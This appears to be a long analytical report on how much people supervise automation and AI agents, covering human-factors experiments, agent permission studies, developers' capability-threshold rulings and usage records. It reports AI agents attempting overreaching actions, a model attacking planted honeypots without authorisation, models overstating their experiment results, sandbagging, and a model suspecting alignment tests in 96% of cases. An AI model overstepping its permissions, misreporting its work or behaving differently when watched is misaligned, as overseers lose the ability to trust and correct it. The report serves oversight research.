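Jamieson and Skraaning objected that these experiments are weak evidence about complex work. Only four of the eighteen tested anyone other than students, and in one of those four, Air Force personnel did a task outside their expertise. Results for routine performance varied across the four experiments. Airline pilots did better with more automation, the Air Force personnel did worse, and the other two groups showed no difference. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and the degree of automation had no effect on it.

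*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports another experiment with pilots, who worked by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made more tracking errors by hand than with either level of automation, but on a monitoring task they responded more slowly under full automation than under partial automation. The slower response resembles the predicted loss of attention, although responding slowly to a monitoring signal is not the same as responding poorly to a failure.

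Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect directly with licensed nuclear operators. Crews in a full-plant simulator followed realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automated support. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance when the automation failed did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex ones.

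Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best argument is that the automation did not fail. It helped operators carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and in the "failure" condition it kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the automated procedures disappear or recommend a wrong step. When the automation works, there is no reason to expect more of it to make crews worse at handling a broken valve, and it might well help.

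An earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning strengthens this objection. It lists results for licensed operators from what seems to be the same experiment, and puts the lack of a performance effect under routine performance, not performance after a breakdown. Yet Wickens and colleagues quote the 2020 paper as stating that the study did not measure routine performance. If the automation was working throughout, the earlier label was arguably right. Under either label, the study measured only one of the two kinds of performance it needed to compare.

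The disagreement about awareness is harder to settle. The measure was based on operators' judgments of how important different readings were in a given situation. Wickens and colleagues argue that a crew might know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and that knowledge of importance may partly reflect general training. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but general training doesn't explain why the same kind of crew scored higher with more automation. The difference was large, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the relevant variation. Automation seems to have improved the crews' grasp of which readings mattered, though the measure doesn't show whether it improved their knowledge of the readings themselves.

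The operators also rated how far "out of the loop" they felt, and their ratings matched the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. That seems defensible, since people can feel less involved without performing worse, but the ratings are a reason not to treat the experiment as a clear refutation of the prediction.

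Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the study, which they say had eight crews in each condition, was too small. A comparison between two conditions of that size would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, about half the time. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore does not rule out a substantial effect. A Bayesian analysis could have measured how strongly the data favoured no effect over a real one.

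The two sides' evidence mostly covers different situations. The meta-analysis shows, with moderate confidence, that students cope worse with the sudden loss of an aid when that aid was more highly automated. The nuclear experiment suggests that automation doesn't necessarily reduce an expert crew's awareness while it is working, which matters to a plant designer because automation works most of the time. Neither tested licensed crews whose automation gives them a wrong instruction, the case that would settle the dispute. Wickens and colleagues accept that the application of their model to complex work is still an open question.

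### Experiments with AI agents

The human factors experiments are mostly about automation built for one task. Since 2025, researchers have begun to vary how much people supervise AI agents. The most informative results so far come from a randomised study of permissions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three arrangements called HITL ("human in the loop"), AUTO and POLICY. Under POLICY, users wrote rules in advance that determined which actions the agent had to ask about. The agent tried to take the actions its job required and seven that went beyond its job. After exclusions, the initial sample had 94 people.

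| | HITL | AUTO | POLICY |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the initial sample | 34 | 44 | 16 |
| Overreaching actions blocked, initial sample | About 60% | About 54% | About 35% |
| Overreaching actions approved, when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The study reports the gaps in blocking rates between the groups, and the percentages in the middle row are calculated from those gaps and the approval rates. The blocking rate for overreaching actions was 25 percentage points lower under POLICY than under HITL (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points), but the agent completed about 4 percentage points more of the required actions under POLICY.

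The small gap between HITL and AUTO could easily be chance. Both groups averaged exactly seven prompts per person, so they had the same number of opportunities to refuse. People in the POLICY group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had sent to them, so their prompts may have covered a different mix of actions. This makes their 67% approval rate less alarming, and the study warns against concluding that writing rules made people more careless.

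The uneven group sizes are a bigger worry. If the experimenters assigned equal numbers of people to the three groups, one group would rarely end up with 16 people and another with 44 by chance. Many people may have given up when they had to write rules. If so, those who finished may have been unusual. The researchers later recruited more people for the rule-writing group and report that the result was similar with and without them.

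These results partly reproduce the older pattern, since deciding in advance slightly improved performance on the required work but greatly reduced protection. The cause may be different, though. The lumberjack effect depends on people losing track of the work. In this experiment, the rules could have let harmful actions through without a prompt, so even a fully alert user would have had no chance to refuse them.

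The HITL figure is arguably the most important one for anyone choosing a permission setting. People could refuse every overreaching action, as at level 5 on the 1978 scale, but they still approved two in five. Fatigue is the usual explanation for careless approval, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. However, seven bad requests in a short study may not tire anyone, so some people may not have recognised the actions as overreach.

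People can also check an agent's work diligently and still miss the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed silent defects (faults that produce no error message) while feeling confident about the work. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. In the payment example, a programmer who reran the existing tests would see them pass under either repair, and only a test with a customer who buys two identical gift cards would expose the worse one.

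### When the agent's work goes well

Other recent experiments vary an agent's autonomy but mainly measure routine performance or attitudes. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, randomly assigned people to register for exams in one of three ways: filling in the form themselves, editing the system's suggestion, or accepting or rejecting a choice the system had made. Of 224 people, 160 started the task. Those who had the system's help finished sooner, made fewer errors and gave up less often than those who worked without it.

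This agrees with the meta-analysis on routine performance, but the measures favor automation. An "error" meant breaking one of the registration rules, so a timetable that followed every rule but contained the wrong exams would not count. Qasemzadeh also found that people intervened less often when the system helped. That result was almost inevitable, because edits to the form counted as interventions and people working by hand had to edit the form to complete it.

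*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared three levels of autonomy for an agent that wrote messages on a person's behalf. The agent needed approval for every message, only for messages that might contain sensitive information, or for none. The experiment measured people's trust in the agent and their concern about privacy. At the highest level, people could watch the conversation but could not intervene, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught a harmful message in time.

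In preliminary research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked an agent that asked for confirmation only at the end. When something had gone wrong, they had to read the whole history to find the error, correct it and have the agent redo the work. But one participant would rather have done the job alone than check every step. Participants were happy with fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

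A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a check takes c seconds, a step takes t seconds to redo, and each step has a small probability p of being wrong. If the user checks every k steps and an error means redoing about half of them, the average cost per step is:

c/k + pkt/2

The best number of steps between checks is k = √(2c/(pt)), where c is the time a check takes, t is the time a step takes and p is the error rate per step. With a 30-second check, a 10-second step and an error rate of 2%, the user should check about every 17 steps. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, 0.5%, the best interval doubles to about 35 steps.

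The calculation assumes that every check finds every error, but the permission study and the coding study both suggest that people miss many errors. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that when a system's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, people can concentrate on the cases that need attention.

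### How much of the ordering has support

A ten-level scale implies nine differences between neighbouring levels, and these experiments support few of them. There is good evidence that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance while the automation works, and weaker evidence that people who relied on a higher degree of automation cope worse when it stops. Both are overall trends, which can hold even if several neighbouring levels are indistinguishable or in the wrong order. The trends may also come partly from including manual work as the lowest level, because a large difference between some automation and none would produce a correlation even if all the automated levels were alike.

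The only experiment here that tested all ten levels of a taxonomy found large differences between some of them, but the ranking did not predict recovery from failure. Whether students could queue actions for the computer was more informative than the level number. This supports Endsley and Kaber's division of work into roles more than the order in which they listed the combinations. Their results also cannot validate the difference between levels 7, 8 and 9 of the 1978 scale, because no levels in their taxonomy differ only in what the computer reports.

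For AI agents, even the broad trend is uncertain. The permission study compared three ways of arranging approval, and two of them gave similar protection. Its clearest result is about rules that users write in advance, and the older scales have no separate level for such rules. No experiment described here measured how many faults people caught when supervising the same agent, with the same hidden faults, at each of Feng and colleagues' five levels.

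Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. A researcher would need about 385 decisions at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catching 60% and 50% of bad actions. If each person made seven decisions, that would take 55 people per level, or 275 for five levels and 550 for ten. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Until someone runs the experiment, a manager choosing between two neighbouring settings would learn more from planting a few known faults in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find.

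## How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A manager can test how well reviewers do their job by planting known faults, but a developer has no equally direct way to test whether a model could do a researcher's job, because no test lasts as long as the job. The developer has to infer from tasks that take a few hours whether the model could do work that takes months. Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of how it did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when its threshold was still the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

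### From test scores to a ruling

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the procedure. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release.)

1. Specialist teams test several versions of the model saved during training, including versions without safety training. They count the best score that any version achieves.
2. The team responsible for AI research risks writes a report that combines the tests with evidence from staff who use the model.
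3. A separate internal team criticises the report.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the ruling.

The main tests were machine learning tasks. Anthropic took most of the cutoffs from experts' solutions and estimated how long an expert would need to match them.

| Task | Cutoff | Expert time | Opus 4.6's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that does a model's calculations | 100 times faster | 1 to 8 hours | 190 times, or 427 with experimental software |
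| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 4 to 8 hours | 34 times |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 4 hours | 22 |
| Write software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | Score of 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series (medium difficulty) | Error of 5.8 or less | 8 hours | 5.76 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 40 hours | 66% |

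Opus 4.6 also missed the cutoff on a harder forecasting task. It scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 cutoff, on a second suite that included scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic researchers had worked on.

Low scores would have settled the question, because a model that can't do these tasks can't do the whole job. High scores settle much less. Anthropic ran each task 30 times and usually reported the best result, so a model that succeeded on only one attempt in twenty would still have a 79% chance of passing:

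1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

This is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability, but that success rate would be too low for someone employed as a researcher. Anthropic instead used the average for a set of 45 software repairs, which were meant to test for a lower threshold than the research tasks. The model solved an average of 21.24, just short of the cutoff of 22.5.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the threshold out.

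### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

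Anthropic contacted the last five to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, though METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly said so.

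METR had further objections. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the ruling, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but thought that people might give more reassuring answers in conversation than on a form. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on programmers accurately, based on its own trials of that effect.

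The staff's comments are more informative than the count. They wrote that the model sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in less than a day with some help, but that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A model that doubles a researcher's output could matter a great deal even if it cannot replace anyone. METR similarly noted that the whole argument ruled out full automation but not a large acceleration with people still choosing the direction.

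METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was probably right, but it made its ruling in February, before the most reassuring evidence was available.

Anthropic was open about its uncertainty. It described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone", called the case for ruling the threshold out weaker than for any earlier model, and saw a high probability that models could cross it in the near future. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard, which it already did, and to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. It made this argument in a sabotage risk report published on 10 February. The ruling therefore changed little in practice, and publishing the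 report was a good way to handle a question that Anthropic could not settle with tests.

Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies in general to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it falls short. On this view, a threshold prompts a company to think about a model but doesn't bind the company.

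### Close to a doubling

Anthropic has judged later models by its newer threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace the company's whole research staff or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed this threshold.

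Rulings on whether a model can replace research staff have been fairly clear. In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview did not seem close to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-assisted research. In July it ruled that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either, and in September it found Claude Mythos 5.1 well below human researchers. Anthropic's 22 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for research staff and reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

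The doubling is much harder to judge. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling, while the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

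METR carried out this review as part of an eleven-week assessment at the company from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

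Anthropic's threshold compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. On METR's central figures, other causes would have raised the pace by a fifth of 0.9, to 1.18 times the old rate. AI has then multiplied the pace by:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Repeating the calculation at the two ends of the confidence interval gives about 1.4 and 2.1. These figures are rough because the 80% is itself a guess, but they show why a threshold of exactly two is hard to apply. The best available estimate is below two, and the interval extends above it.

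Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping its competitors. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. Williams and Freund had already objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

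An evaluator normally sees far less than METR did in those eleven weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

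### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's evidence about Astra was easier to interpret because an exploit (a way of using a software flaw to break into a system) can be tested to see whether it works. There is no such test for a researcher's judgement.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits "without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security once it could not rule out this level, before it had determined whether a model had reached it.

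By 1 September OpenAI had three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI gave this result less weight.
- OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra gained control far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
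- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Both conditions require the model to work with little guidance. This makes sense because such a model lets people with no expertise carry out expert attacks, lets one attacker run many at once, and could do harm without any attacker if it pursued the wrong goals. But like other tests of unaided success, the requirement doesn't cover what a model could do with expert help. A criminal group with an expert to choose each step could do much the same damage with a model that fell short of Critical.

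OpenAI published less about the model's independence than about its skill. Its post doesn't include a count of how often the experts stepped in, and the detailed examples cover only a few systems, whereas the first condition requires "many". The ruling is still convincing because the model did things that few people can do. But OpenAI reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence, and another company could have read "many" more strictly.

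The tests also used a version of Astra with special access for security work, which most customers don't get. That version is the right one for judging a capability, but an ordinary customer's agent might refuse the same job. OpenAI (2026) later released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical rating.

### METR's time horizon

Tests in different fields use different units, so METR has tried to express a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. METR gives a model many software tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve:

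P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the horizon at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with nearly five for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete 12-hour tasks alone. If b were 1, it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about three hours, and 90% on tasks of about 80 minutes. An entry-level researcher handles projects of a week or more, so a 12-hour horizon fits the staff's view that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace one.

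The measure works only while some tasks are too hard for the model. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Outsiders have tried to extend the series from other benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that Mythos Preview was 2.86 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6, which gives:

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

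This is an extrapolation, and nobody tested the model on a representative set of 87-hour tasks. It assumes that gains on other benchmarks still translate into the ability to complete longer tasks at the same rate as before, and that assumption itself needs checking.

The tasks also tend to have clear instructions and checkable answers. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poor measures of success, which a longer time horizon would not have shown. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

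### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two results from October 2026 seem to conflict about how good models are at research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

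Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such a method.

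The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the gap. They also tested different abilities, and a researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment on a given problem without ever coming up with an important new method.

Each study is relevant to a different half of Anthropic's threshold. Epoch AI's result is evidence against AI being able to replace the research staff, which includes the people who invent methods. But the result covers only one method, and most human researchers would also fail a test that depended on making one hard discovery.

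*TasteVal* is more relevant to the pace of progress. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits a lab's progress, a model that needs less than half as much could speed it up considerably, though probably by a factor of less than 2.3. If progress grew with the square root of experimental computing power, for example, it would be about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3), and doubling it would take models four times as efficient as the experts. Models would reach that level in under three months if the reported trend continued. They could therefore plausibly double the pace of progress while still failing at the kind of invention Epoch AI tested.

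### When a test misleads

A poor choice of scaffolding can hide a large part of what a model can do. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold one with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold one about 40, so changing the scaffold moved the model's result from just under a day's expert work to more than a week's. By contrast, on a software benchmark, a longer prompt that urged the model to explore the code and write its own tests raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%.

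A ruling that a model has not crossed a threshold is always provisional, because someone may build a better scaffold after release. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its survey by asking about the next three months. OpenAI's ruling on Astra is safer in this respect, since better elicitation could only have strengthened it.

A test is saturated when a model passes most of it and the score stops being informative. Opus 4.6 solved almost all of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, so the next model could get the same score whether it was slightly or vastly better. Developers can write harder tests, but a task that takes an expert a month to complete takes months to prepare and check.

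Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, so this suspicion matters most for Anthropic's threshold on misaligned systems, where part of the argument is that models aren't inclined to commit sabotage.

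Suppose testers run 500 trials and see no sabotage. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. But if only the 4% of trials in which the model doesn't suspect a test are informative, they have 20 useful trials, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. Suspicion therefore makes a clean result much weaker evidence, even though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

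For capability thresholds, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. A model can also fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the elicitation was weak. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. It also reran some behavioural tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, which is a more direct check than asking the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations.

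Evaluators now also depend on the models they test. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is partly circular, since a model with such goals could have influenced the evidence, and it will be harder to rely on as models improve. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's study suggest that a model's account of an experiment needs checking even if the model has no hidden goals.

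### Whether thresholds predict harm

No developer appears to have shown that models above one of these thresholds cause more harm than models just below it. The rulings are too recent, and developers change safeguards at the same time as the rating. The months of public use that METR cited for Opus 4.6 come closest to a check on a ruling, but they test only a prediction that something would not happen, and the public might not hear if a company had automated its own research.

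A capability rating can be a poor predictor of behaviour, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted "honeypots", security systems that a model could attack without authorisation instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity, tried to reach them in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which has the higher rating of Critical, never tried.

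The rating can still be right, because Astra could do more damage if it did attack something, and a criminal would rather have it than Sol. But a manager who used the ratings to decide which model needed closer supervision could easily choose the wrong one.

Even when a test more closely resembles a real harm, its result can depend on the time allowed and the cutoff chosen. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts with PhDs tried to write a procedure for reconstructing a virus. They made an average of 6.6 critical errors with help from Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with help from the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, so the newer model may not have been less useful. Anthropic had also tightened its cutoff from 4.5 errors to 1.8 after consulting experts. The ruling would have been the same under either cutoff, but an extra day or a different cutoff could have changed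 a closer result.

The safeguards have a similar gap. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries:

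1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

The combined protection is probably much stronger than this figure suggests, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers, stricter rules for risky accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task. OpenAI doesn't explain in its post why a refusal rate of 91.5% is enough for a Critical model, or what rate would have been too low. OpenAI and others in the industry are still defining a common rating system for jailbreaks, so developers don't yet have an agreed way to state how strong such a safeguard should be.

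## What records of deployed agents show about who decides

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some counts of how often users approve, interrupt and redirect their agents. The counts come from companies that sell the agents, but they are the best evidence so far on how people and agents divide decisions in practice, which tests before release can't show.

### Approving less, interrupting more

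Anthropic used two sources of data for its February study of agent autonomy. The first was Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. Its analysis of questions and interruptions, for example, used 500,000 sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one separately.

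In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each stretch of work from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the increase, because it was smooth across model releases. That is reasonable, though the increase could also look smooth if users adopted each new model gradually.

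The figures on experience are more informative about authority.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

People who approve fewer commands themselves interrupt the agent more, because once they turn on automatic approval they can object only by interrupting. A user who reviews each command can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, and so has little reason to interrupt.

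This change of setting could even account for the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt 1% of the time when they approve each action and 21% of the time when they don't. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of the work, the overall rate of interruption rises from 5% to 9%:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

In that case, nobody would have become more watchful. But the two rates would have to differ by a factor of 21, which seems too large, so experienced users probably also monitor more closely or take on harder work, both of which Anthropic suggests.

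The experienced users may also differ from other users in ways besides experience. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference in approval may therefore reflect differences between heavy and light users, rather than changes in the same people as they learned.

These users are hard to place on any single ranking. A user who turns on automatic approval moves the agent from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, because the user gives up the right to approve each action in advance. But the same user then uses the right to stop the agent more often, and a single number can't show both changes. The user-role scale of Feng and colleagues has a similar problem. Its "observer" can't correct the agent, but 32% of interruptions in Claude Code were to supply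 missing technical context or corrections, after which the agent could carry on.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The records support the claim about how people prefer to work, but they are weaker evidence for the advice to regulators, because Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that each style of supervision let through. The permission experiment described earlier also gives reason to doubt approval prompts, since people approved two in five of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

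### When the agent asks

Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that laid out the two payment repairs and asked the programmer to pick one would be counted in the 35%.

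In these cases the person makes the choice, but only if the agent decides to ask. None of the permission settings in the payment example reflected this. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask needless questions. A count of its questions also leaves out the ones it should have asked.

Customers' agents in the sample appeared to get less human supervision on harder tasks. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Overall, 73% of calls in the sample appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

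Claude made these classifications. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which pushes the percentages for involvement up. The percentages may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests and harmed nobody.

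### What to do and how to do it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks directly at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions determine the goal, the approach and when the work is finished. Execution decisions settle the details, such as which commands to run, which files to edit and what code to write.

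On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The word "execution" is misleading for readers used to the four stages of automation, because deciding which command to run belongs to the stage of choosing an action, and only running it belongs to the stage of carrying it out. The study therefore splits the choosing stage into planning, where people made most of the decisions, and execution, where Claude did. Rating that stage at a single level would hide this split, which is the most useful finding.

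The division also affected how long Claude worked between instructions. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices, and experts' sessions ended in verified success about twice as often. Long stretches without instructions may therefore come from users who know what to ask for, as well as from users who have stopped paying attention.

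The percentages weight all decisions equally, so choosing a file to edit might count as much as choosing how the shop handles repeat payments. A classifier that reads a transcript may also miss a choice that nobody mentioned. If the agent blocked any second payment made within a minute of the first and never raised the alternative, the record might contain no decision about it. The percentages also describe who decided, not who had the right to, and a user who let Claude choose every file could usually have overruled it.

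### Three agent-workdays for each human one

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes agents working on AI research. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median member of the organisation, counting managers and people who build infrastructure, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

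A ratio of 3.1 is about 25 hours of agent work per person per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day watching agents could give each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes. Most of that work must therefore go ahead without anyone watching it live. But the total includes all running time, useful or not, so an agent that repeats a mistake all night adds to it.

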